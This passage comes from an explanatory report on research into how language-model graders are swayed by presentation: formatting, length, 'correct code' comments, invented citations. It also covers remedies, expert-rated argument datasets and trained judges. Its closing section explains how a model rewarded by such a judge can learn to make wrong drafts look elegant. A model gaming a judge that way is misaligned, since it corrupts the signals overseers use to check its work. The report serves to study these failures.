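Over all subjects in the study, Llama 4 Maverick gave proofs an average score of 0.901 on a 0-to-1 scale, which was 0.106 above the experts' average of 0.795. In combinatorics alone, it scored proofs 0.36 above the experts. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 below the experts, possibly because the experts accepted standard steps that the proofs left out.

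These inflated scores alone don't demonstrate style bias. The proofs differed in content, and a grader may simply miss the error in an unsound proof. Gonzalez and colleagues read some of Llama 4 Maverick's gradings and thought it approved proofs for their surface coherence. But when they let graders write out an analysis, the graders often described a serious flaw and still gave a pass or an overly generous score, so the fault in those cases lay in how they converted criticism into a score.

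Gonzalez and colleagues tested presentation more directly by measuring how densely each proof used LaTeX, the typesetting code in which mathematicians write formulas. This density correlated at 0.169 with Qwen 2.5 Max's scores and 0.157 with Llama 4 Maverick's. For GPT-5.2 Pro the correlation was −0.036, too small to distinguish from zero. Even for Qwen, LaTeX density accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores.

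Gonzalez and colleagues describe the positive correlations between notation density and score for two graders as a preference for dense notation regardless of correctness. But they don't report adjusting for the experts' marks, and an impartial grader would show the same pattern if sound proofs tended to contain more notation. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores, which had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' marks, provide a partial check. If notation and soundness were closely related, its scores should also have risen with notation, unless it also marked dense notation down. They didn't rise, so the other two graders probably do have a small bias. Gonzalez and colleagues did adjust for the experts' marks when they tested whether graders give higher scores to models from their own family, and found very small effects. The same analysis for notation would settle whether graders are biased towards it.

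### Student answers

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, used the fixed-content design on student-style answers. They wrote correct answers to 20 questions in each of mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote every answer three times, once with grammatical errors, once in informal language and once with the phrasing of a non-native speaker. One informal answer begins "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Two open models scored every version from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, style or informal language.

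The essays lost marks in every condition:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |

In programming, the penalties were close to zero. In mathematics, only one of the six results was statistically significant, a 0.40-point penalty from Qwen for non-native phrasing. With 18 tests in all, one such result could easily be due to chance.

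Jadhav and colleagues conclude that style matters more when grading is more subjective. That is plausible, since a grader can confirm that x = 4 however the student explains it, but has to form a general impression of an essay. But the mathematics result is weak support, because the graders gave nearly full marks to almost every answer, which left little variation for style to influence. An essay's content is also harder to hold fixed than an equation's when the style changes, since a slangy version of an argument may leave out a qualification. The study also used only 20 essays and two models from 2024, which is a small basis for a general rule.

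### Equivalent code

Presentation can also have a large effect when graders judge whether code is correct, even though that question is as objective as any they have to decide. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They removed all comments, then made changes that don't affect what a program does. In one version they replaced every variable name with 24 random letters, and in another they added the comment "correct code" at the top.

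Because the study includes incorrect programs, its results can be converted into likelihood ratios. These are for the verdict "correct" on Python programs:

| Grader | Original code | Random variable names | "Correct code" comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

With the comment added, GPT-4o accepted 92% of correct programs, up from 85%, and 49% of incorrect ones, up from 37%. Like the people shown symmetrical dots, it accepted more correct and incorrect answers. The increase was larger for incorrect programs, so its acceptance became weaker evidence of correctness.

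The comment is a claim about the code, so its effect on a grader reflects undue trust in that claim more than a response to style. The variable names are a better test of style. Random names make a program harder for people to read, so graders' preference for them can't come from the ease of reading that misleads people. Moon and colleagues suggest that graders treat long names as a sign of sophistication. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, names of two or more random letters made the grader more likely to accept code, and longer names strengthened the effect.

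Adding one unused function to a program had no consistent effect. Adding eight raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance of incorrect Python programs from 37% to 53%. Comments that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect, cutting GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 87% to 60%.

This complicates the idea that style matters mainly in subjective grading. Jadhav and colleagues used basic programming tasks, which their graders could probably check with confidence. Moon and colleagues' graders often misjudged even the unaltered contest programs, so they were less certain and irrelevant features could sway them more easily. The difficulty of checking the work may matter more than whether it has an objective answer. Moon and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may check such programs more reliably.

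### Research ideas

Ji and colleagues took 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had a model write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding verbose detail, a grand vision or overconfident claims. Others changed the substance by removing supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful information.

Across four general-purpose graders, changing the style moved scores by an average of 0.57 points, whether up or down. This figure doesn't subtract the changes a grader would make on a second reading. Clarity scores moved most, by 1.19 points, which isn't necessarily a mistake because a verbose version of an idea may be less clear.

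More troubling, the graders gave the version with better substance a higher score only 50% of the time. When a strong idea in plain words competed with a weak one in impressive language, they scored the strong one higher 55% of the time. These results are slightly better than guessing, because ties counted as failures. The graders also differed hugely from one another. With no background literature supplied, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored the strong idea higher 94% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 1% of the time.

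A small style shift does not by itself show that a grader is good, because a grader that gave everything the same mark would have no style bias either. OpenReviewer, a grader built for scientific reviewing, had an average shift of only 0.08 when Ji and colleagues gave it papers from the idea's field. But it never scored the better substance higher.

Style changes could also alter which ideas a research group would pursue. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, changing the style replaced about 5% of the top five on average and 16% of the top 30.

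### Formatting and length

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured how five graders from 2024 and 2025 respond to formatting and length. In one test, the grader compared an answer in plain prose with the same answer in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. In another, it compared an answer with a padded version about 2.8 times as long. The grader could declare a tie, which was the right verdict on the markdown pairs and a reasonable one on the padded pairs.

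Soumik's bias score is the share of pairs in which the grader preferred the markdown or padded version, minus the share in which it preferred the other version. A score of 1 means the grader always chose the markdown or padded version, and 0 means it had no overall preference.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, instead took existing pairs of answers and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the grader's verdict. The table compares the two methods on the same five graders.

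| Grader | Preference for markdown (Soumik) | Preference for padding (Soumik) | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.003 |

Two of the graders strongly preferred padded answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash moderately preferred them, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answer. With only 50 pairs, Claude's score reflects a net difference of six, and GPT-4o's a net difference of two.

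All 21 graders that Norman and colleagues tested, including several from early 2026, had length correlations below 0.011. They conclude that length bias is now small, at least under the one set of instructions they used. But their method finds almost no length bias in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which preferred padding in Soumik's direct test. Ordinary long answers differ from short ones in content as well as length. A grader could reward useful detail in some long answers and penalize digressions in others, which would leave the correlation near zero. The low correlations therefore don't rule out an effect of padding on the newer graders.

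Some preference for markdown may be sensible, since headings help readers navigate a text. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred the markdown version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the five model graders preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time.

Formatting may have decided these comparisons only because the content was the same. When Soumik paired a complete answer with a shortened version, each of the five graders chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. A grader that prefers the markdown version of an answer to the same answer in plain prose might still choose a correct answer in plain prose over a wrong one with headings.

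### Graders released in 2026

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, using Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B, both released in 2026, and the slightly older gpt-oss-120b. They improved the presentation of wrong answers and made the correct ones plainer. On school arithmetic problems, for example, the wrong solution had LaTeX equations and labelled steps, while the right one was plain text.

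With the formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right solution 97.6% of the time and Gemma 4 91.2%. The formatting had little effect on these graders, since they made few errors and might have made some of them without it. Confident wording also did little harm, with Claude choosing correctly 99.0% of the time and Gemma 4 92.8%. Padding the wrong answer lowered Gemma 4's accuracy to 76.4%, compared with 94.0% for Claude.

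Invented citations lowered accuracy much more. When the wrong answer cited a nonexistent expert or study, Claude was right 78.8% of the time and Gemma 4 only 51.0%. The questions in this test invite common misconceptions, and a grader can't work out the answers as it can in arithmetic. This again suggests that presentation matters most when the grader can't easily check the content, although confident wording had little effect on questions from the same collection.

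Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompts to five graders from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and to the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Swapping the order of two answers had little effect on the 2026 graders, changing at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for the older two. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five newer graders penalised it, despite instructions to ignore length.

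The 2026 graders reacted to emotional tone and citations at least as strongly as the older graders did. Averaged over all the tests, they had an excess of 8.6 to 11.3 changed verdicts per 100, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. So newer graders have lost some biases, but irrelevant features don't seem to sway them less overall.

These results are less alarming for anyone who mainly cares about correctness. In the tests of tone and padding, both answers were correct and the "better" one was only clearer and more coherent, so a changed verdict doesn't mean that the grader accepted a wrong answer. An angry rewrite may also be less clear, and padding usually makes an explanation worse. Lukassen and colleagues found that some emotional rewrites changed nearly every grader's verdict and others almost none, which could mean that some rewrites altered more than the tone. Some of the invented citations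 were also absurd. A sensible grader could mark down one answer, about a bird leaving its nest, for including a made-up quotation from Nelson Mandela.

The study also covers eight typed decision models, such as Jev, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing an explanation. They cost far less than ordinary graders but were more biased. When Lukassen and colleagues gave the better answer an emotional tone, a typical decision model chose it 42% of the time, down from 99%.

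### What the remedies gain and cost

Telling a grader to ignore style often fails. Jadhav and colleagues gave their graders clear instructions, but the graders still marked down informal essays. Ji and colleagues asked graders to consider the influence of style before scoring, but style still shifted scores by about the same amount on average.

Yin and colleagues had more success with a specific warning, such as telling the grader to watch for citations that make an answer look authoritative. They also tried self-critique, in which the grader gives a verdict, examines it for a named bias, and decides again. The table shows how often two of the graders chose the correct answer.

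| Feature of the wrong answer | Grader | No remedy | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Professional formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Greater length | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

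The warning helped most with citations and didn't help with formatting. Self-critique helped with citations, formatting and length, but it requires running the grader again for every verdict. It helped less with citations because the grader often recognised that a citation was fake and the claim false, yet still concluded that its first verdict was unbiased. Claude improved less on both citations and length when Yin and colleagues asked it to look for "any systematic bias" than when they named the bias.

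These gains may not carry over to ordinary use, because the impressively presented answer was always wrong. A grader that chose the plainer answer every time would have scored 100%. To show that a warning improves judgment and doesn't just reverse the bias, researchers would also need to put the citations and formatting on correct answers.

A common precaution is to have the grader compare each pair of answers in both orders. This doubles the number of comparisons and addresses the effect of order, but not of style. Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences on ordinary conversations from 63.5% to 68.2%. But on a set of problems where one answer was clearly better and the other superficially attractive, it reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62%, because a tie was always wrong there.

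Having the grader reason step by step before its verdict needs only one call, though a longer one. On those harder problems, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87% and cut its preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, which is still large. Soumik's most successful method on ordinary conversations combined step-by-step reasoning, a list of criteria and both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%, but also slightly increased its preference for markdown.

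More detailed criteria have had mixed results. Wu and Aji found that scoring qualities such as factual accuracy separately improved model graders' evaluations, but not crowd workers'. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them, the correlation between its scores and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67. They take this to suggest that better instructions would bring little further improvement. But the experts had used the less strict scheme, so even a grader that followed the stricter one perfectly might have agreed with them less.

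For code, Moon and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging a program. This roughly halved the average effect of irrelevant changes on incorrect Python programs, from 8.4 percentage points to 4.1. But it also made the grader too strict, so that it accepted only 64% of correct, unaltered programs, down from 80%. Its overall accuracy fell from 72% to 67%. Where real tests exist, running them avoids the problem.

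Ji and colleagues trained a small second model to describe an idea's style and list what the grader should disregard. With its help, the four general-purpose graders recognised better substance 76% of the time, up from 50%, and preferred a strong plain idea to a weak impressive one 90% of the time, up from 55%. The average style shift fell only from 0.57 to 0.50, so most of the gain came from the graders responding more strongly to substance. This remedy needs training data, plus an extra model run for every idea.

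A grader's uncertainty can show where a second opinion is worthwhile. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, an irrelevant change reversed 30% of the verdicts that typed decision models gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. But an emotional tone or a citation on the better answer reversed even confident verdicts, so high confidence doesn't guarantee that a verdict will withstand such changes.

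Soumik also recommends putting all answers into the same format before grading them, although the study didn't test this. This is easy to do and removes the formatting differences behind the markdown preference, but it doesn't change tone or padding. For proofs, it could also remove useful information. Dividing an argument into lemmas is partly formatting, but it also shows how the author has broken up the problem, which is part of what a judge of elegance needs to see.

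## Can a model be trained to judge arguments by their content?

Warnings, criteria and second looks leave the grader itself unchanged, but developers can also train it on the verdicts of people who have studied the content closely. For code, tests can supply the verdicts instead, and for formal mathematics a proof checker can. Nobody has an answer key for a philosophical argument or a plan for governing AI, so experts have to supply those verdicts.

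### Rating critiques instead of conclusions

Philosophers rarely settle a debate, but they often agree on which arguments matter. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) builds on this agreement. For example, nobody knows whether utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total good they produce, is the best moral theory. But if someone defends it only for finite cases, both sides can see that an objection about infinite amounts of good is nearly irrelevant.

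Each entry in their dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), has a short text that takes a position, a critique of that text, and expert ratings of the critique from 0 to 1. The topics include philosophy, decision theory, politics and AI safety. By August 2026 the dataset contained 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026).

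The experts rate several qualities separately:

- **Centrality:** how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.
- **Correctness:** what share of the critique is true.
- **Clarity:** whether a reader who makes an effort can work out exactly what the critique means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of the text does no work, such as a remark that the position ignores complexities which the critic never names.

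They also rate whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and give an overall score.

Strength multiplied by centrality measures how far a critique refutes the position. Suppose that, according to a position, X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and either would establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. A critique that completely refutes X has a strength of 1. It lowers the chance of Z by a third, to 50%, so its centrality is 1/3.

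Under these rules, an entirely correct critique can be worthless because it attacks a trivial point, while one that contains a false aside can still refute the position. A dense but rigorous proof gets full marks for clarity, even if it is hard to read. Appeals to authority add nothing to strength, so "most philosophers reject this view" scores zero by itself. Many model graders would fail to apply this rule, given how easily invented citations swayed them.

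Presentation still affects the overall score somewhat. Raters multiply strength by centrality, then adjust the result. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation surrounded by muddled and mistaken text might get 0.5 instead of 1.

### A neat critique that is wrong

Many philosophers hold that purely descriptive premises can't establish a moral conclusion. One position in the dataset claims to do exactly that:

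1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the argument fails because premise 1 already contains an "ought". This critique is short, clear and aimed at the heart of the argument, but it is wrong because premise 1 only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. In the same way, someone can report that she believes in ghosts without claiming that ghosts exist.

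According to a longer critique, the problem is premise 2. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes that people ought to do something, they ought to do it. The premise therefore implies a moral claim, even though it doesn't contain the word "ought".

Three experts rated both critiques. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, also rated the short one.

| | Short critique: experts | Short critique: Claude Opus 4 | Longer critique: experts |
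|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00–0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00–0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 0.00–0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95–1.00 |

A judge who went by economy and clarity would have preferred the wrong critique. Claude noted that premise 1 describes a belief but still concluded that it "smuggles in normative content." Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. They found that showing models some rated examples first prevented some of these mistakes.

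### How far the experts agree

A rating is only useful as a target if other experts would give a similar one. To test this, four to six experts independently rated 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement as a weighted average of the differences across the rubric. Each expert differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 or 0.07 after it. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17.

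That comparison favours the experts, because their own ratings are part of the average. A fairer comparison uses 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld rated. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's by 0.208. So Oesterheld agreed with Cooper noticeably more than GPT-5 did, but still far from perfectly.

The experts disagreed mostly about how to interpret a text, though sometimes their intuitions also differed. One position is that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. According to one critique, it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Four experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and discussion didn't resolve the difference. But the group largely agreed on the strength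 of another critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion, which supports the idea that people can rate an argument without first settling the debate.

Discussion also helped in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study that asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss them in pairs and revise their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before discussion, close to chance, and 68% afterwards among judgments the researchers held with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores raised it to 77%. On those 92 pairs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points.

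The LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, so a high score means agreement with a small group of experts, and mainly with Cooper.

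LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. A test of logical consistency, such as never rating "A and B" more probable than A, and a test of reasoning about decision theory make up 20% each. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index in August 2026, at 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Even with perfect marks on the other two tests, it must have scored at least 56 on LMCA. Cooper and colleagues report that the best LMCA scores were still well below the ceiling, but they loosely expect models to start approaching it in about a year.

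### Training a judge on the ratings

In a 2026 experiment, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers on the LMCA project tested whether these ratings could improve a model's judgment as well as measure it. They used Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, and proceeded as follows:

1. They showed the model a position and a critique, and asked for a rating as a single digit from 0 to 9.
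2. They read off the probability that the model gave to each digit and took the average. If it gave 6 and 8 a 50% chance each, for example, its rating was 7.
3. They adjusted a small set of added weights to move those probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating.
4. After three passes through the training critiques, they tested the model on critiques they had held back.

The bell curve stops the model from matching a middling rating by splitting its probability between 0 and 9, which it could have done if the researchers had trained only on the average. The curve also penalises near misses less than large errors, which makes sense because the experts' ratings are uncertain. The model didn't write out any reasoning, since the dataset has many ratings but few explanations to learn from.

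The main measure was ranking error. Suppose an expert rates two critiques of the same position 0.9 and 0.2. If a model ranks them the wrong way round, its error is the difference between the ratings, 0.7. If it rates them equally, its error is half that, and if it ranks them correctly, its error is zero. The researchers averaged these errors over the pairs of critiques for each position, then over positions. In the 2025 version of the dataset, random guessing produced an error of 0.173.

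Training reduced the error for all five ways of splitting the data. It closed about half the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained judge often did as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models had the advantage of reasoning in writing, and their ratings were averaged over three attempts.

Three passes turned out to be too few. The researchers trained for longer on one of the five divisions, with these ranking errors on the held-back critiques:

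| Language of the critiques | Before training | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The error in English fell by about half, although the longer run trained on only 262 critiques instead of 343. In a separate small test, Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.0501 with written reasoning. The trained Qwen judge may therefore be close to Opus in accuracy, but the two figures come from different sets of critiques, and the researchers tried the longer training on only one division.

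### Did it learn to judge content?

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One set of held-back critiques included 100 nearly worthless ones, which the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The table shows how the model scored them.

| Author | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or above before | Scored 0.9 or above after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
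| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Becoming stricter with everything could give a judge the zeros in the last column but not the better rankings, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. But a judge that learned to mark down only model-written critiques would rank better, since these are disproportionately weak in LMCA. Cooper and colleagues warned about such cues before anyone trained on the data, noting that the long critiques they had written themselves, in a distinctive style, were almost always strong.

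The researchers therefore tested the trained judge on reworded critiques. It kept its advantage over the untrained model, so it hadn't just memorised the original wording. Both models gave the reworded critiques very similar scores to the originals. But the untrained model did so while still giving high marks to worthless critiques, so stable scores under rewording are weak evidence that a judge is following the argument.

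Rewording a critique can leave many cues in place, such as its length, its number of points, or a stock objection that language models tend to produce. The researchers acknowledge that their judge could be relying on such cues. Translation into Mandarin removes more of the original style. In Mandarin, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five divisions after three passes, but twelve passes cut the error by 44% on the one division where the researchers tried it.

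The difference between 29% and 10% is also hard to interpret because of how Cooper and colleagues chose the model-written critiques. They generated a large number, had their best model judges rate them, and added to the dataset those on which the judges disagreed, along with some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly. The worthless model-written critiques in the dataset were therefore selected partly for their ability to fool model judges. This selection was fairly weak and didn't target Qwen in particular, but it could account for some of the difference, so we can't conclude that Qwen prefers machine-written prose by a factor of three.

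The judge probably learned something about content, but how much is unclear. Its gains persisted after rewording, and it stopped giving high scores to worthless critiques written by people, though there were only about four of those. A more direct test would keep the style and change the argument. For example, someone could edit the longer critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument to place the error in premise 1 instead of premise 2, with almost no change in length or tone. A judge that follows the argument should then give the critique a much lower score. Researchers could also check whether the judge ranks good critiques above bad ones when a language model wrote all of them.

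The researchers' next step is to use such judges as rewards, and they expect models to find ways to exploit them.

### Judges trained on how work was received

Experts take 5 to 15 minutes to rate even a short critique. Millions of citations and journal decisions already exist, and two research groups have used them to train judges of what they call scientific taste.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and impact as expected citations. They built about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had significantly more citations. For each pair, a model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing and picked one paper. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for picking the more cited one.

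On 1,000 test pairs, training raised the accuracy of one Qwen model from 69.7% to 82.7%. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training, and 1,000 pairs are too few to tell which of the two is better. The trained model did about as well on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data ended. Training also raised its accuracy at predicting which of two machine-learning papers had higher peer-review scores, from 76.8% to 88.5%. It improved on pairs of papers linked to the same researcher too, so it wasn't just recognising the work of prominent people.

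The judge's reasons can be about popularity. In one example, it correctly predicted that a paper on an optimisation algorithm would get more citations than one on generating training data. Its reasoning covered the topic's relevance, "citation momentum" and how quickly each area changes.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations accumulate over years and depend partly on a journal's prestige and the authors' networks. They trained models in eight social sciences to predict which of four journal tiers had published a study. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing.

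In management, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The best trained model placed 59.2% of studies in the right tier. When a clear majority of the experts agreed on a tier, they were right 41.6% of the time. Eleven leading models without this training averaged 31.1%, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, put 87% of the studies in a single tier.

This doesn't make the trained model a better judge of ideas than the editors. It had been trained on thousands of examples of the outcome it had to predict, while the editors agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. Gong and colleagues had also removed each study's methods and results, leaving only its research question and theory, so nobody could tell from the texts whether a study supported its conclusion. Some models may also have relied partly on phrasing. When the researchers cut the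 texts down to short statements of the idea, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, although the larger GPT-4.1's fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%.

### Proposals compared with the next year's papers

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models propose the research that a field goes on to do. They gave six models access to the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers from 2026.

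The measure of success was how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. The models' proposals reached about 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. They often addressed the same problems as the human papers but rarely in the same way. For instance, one human paper adapts a model to a changing environment by updating a small set of added weights. A proposal for the same problem leaves the weights unchanged and has the model look up stored observations. This approach could work even though it doesn't match the human paper.

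A low match might mean that the models' ideas are poor, or only that they are different. Eleven reviewers scored 96 model proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which was which. On a scale of 0 to 100, they gave the human papers 71 for expected success and the proposals 50. Proposals that matched a human paper averaged 54, and those that didn't averaged 47. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched ideas are weaker rather than overlooked.

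The evidence for that conclusion is modest. The two groups of proposals differed by only about one point in overall rating. Reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals were machine-written, which may have influenced their scores, and nobody carried out the proposed research.

The results for the six models suggest that a model that matches more human ideas does not necessarily have better ones. Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and received the lowest ratings from reviewers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had among the fewest matches but the highest overall rating, and its proposals scored slightly higher than the human papers for soundness.

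### Predicting approval and predicting truth

A judge trained on how a field received past work can be only as good a guide to truth as the field's own preferences. Suppose that, when one of two papers is right and the other wrong, the field cites the right one more in 60% of cases. A judge that predicts citations with 83% accuracy, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with which paper is right, will pick the right paper

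0.83 × 0.60 + 0.17 × 0.40 = 0.57

or 57% of the time. A perfect predictor of citations would reach 60%. If the field's citations didn't favour the right paper at all, even a perfect predictor would do no better than a coin toss.

The 60% is invented, and neither group measured the real figure. It probably differs between fields, and it may fall when a field changes direction, as McAllister's account of taste suggests. A judge trained on what astronomers admired in 1600 would have marked down Kepler's ellipses. Gong and colleagues say that a journal's tier is "not a measure of objective merit", and warn that their models may inherit a bias against novel work. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste by how fast papers gain citations, also suggests that citations are a flawed proxy.

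Both groups argue that their judges are useful anyway. Models now produce research ideas much faster than people can assess them, so someone has to decide which to read first. Gong and colleagues propose using a trained judge only where it is confident and leaving the rest to human reviewers. Their models predicted the right tier 94.6% of the time on average in the tenth of cases where they were most confident. Tong and colleagues add that experienced researchers are scarce and usually know only a few fields well, whereas a judge trained only on computer science papers also got better at predicting citations in mathematics and physics.

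This is a reasonable case for using such a judge to guide discovery, as physicists have used beauty. Someone still has to check the ideas it selects, and current models are poor at the most basic check, whether a planned experiment could test its hypothesis. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 proposals from machine-learning papers, with the results removed. The labels came from the original peer reviewers' scores for soundness, which they had rated separately from novelty or overall merit.

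On average, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones, so an approval had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. When the researchers told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, those figures fell to 36.2% and 19.9%. This raised the likelihood ratio to 1.8, but the models rejected nearly two-thirds of the sound proposals, and GPT-5.4 rejected all of them.

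Some of these apparent errors may have arisen because the original reviewers had seen the papers' results and the models had not. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers label 327 of the proposals from the same text the models were given. Under ordinary instructions, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals the researchers considered unsound.

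## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a judge of good arguments?

When developers use a judge's scores as a reward, rather than only to evaluate finished drafts, the model learns to write drafts that the judge scores highly. A feature that used to be a sign of correct work can then stop being one.

### Choosing drafts and changing them

In the invented example from the start, 30% of drafts are correct, and 60% of the correct drafts and 40% of the incorrect ones look elegant. If a reader samples several drafts and keeps one that looks elegant, it will be correct 39% of the time, however many drafts the reader samples. With ten drafts, at least one will almost certainly look elegant, but the reader can't use the label to choose between the elegant ones.

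A judge who ranks the drafts can do even worse. Suppose 30% of drafts are correct, and 1% of correct drafts and 5% of incorrect ones are extremely elegant. The most elegant of 100 drafts will be extremely elegant about 98% of the time, but only 8% of extremely elegant drafts are correct. Extreme elegance is therefore evidence of error in this pool, even though elegance in general is still evidence of correctness.

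Training changes the pool of drafts being judged. When developers reward a model for drafts that look elegant, it can increase its reward in two ways, which the table compares.

| What the model learns | Drafts that are correct | Drafts that look elegant | Elegant drafts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 46% | 39% |
| To solve twice as many problems | 60% | 52% | 69% |
| To make 90% of wrong drafts look elegant | 30% | 81% | 22% |

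In the last row, an elegant draft is correct 22% of the time and a plain one 63% of the time, so elegance is evidence that a draft is wrong. Solving twice as many problems would be far more useful but would earn much less reward, because correct drafts look elegant only somewhat more often than wrong ones. Even a model that never made a mistake would earn the reward only 60% of the time.

A judge that is hard to fool reverses these incentives. If the judge accepted at most 10% of wrong drafts, however polished, the model could increase its reward by much only by being right more often or by writing up its correct drafts better.

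### More approval, more mistakes

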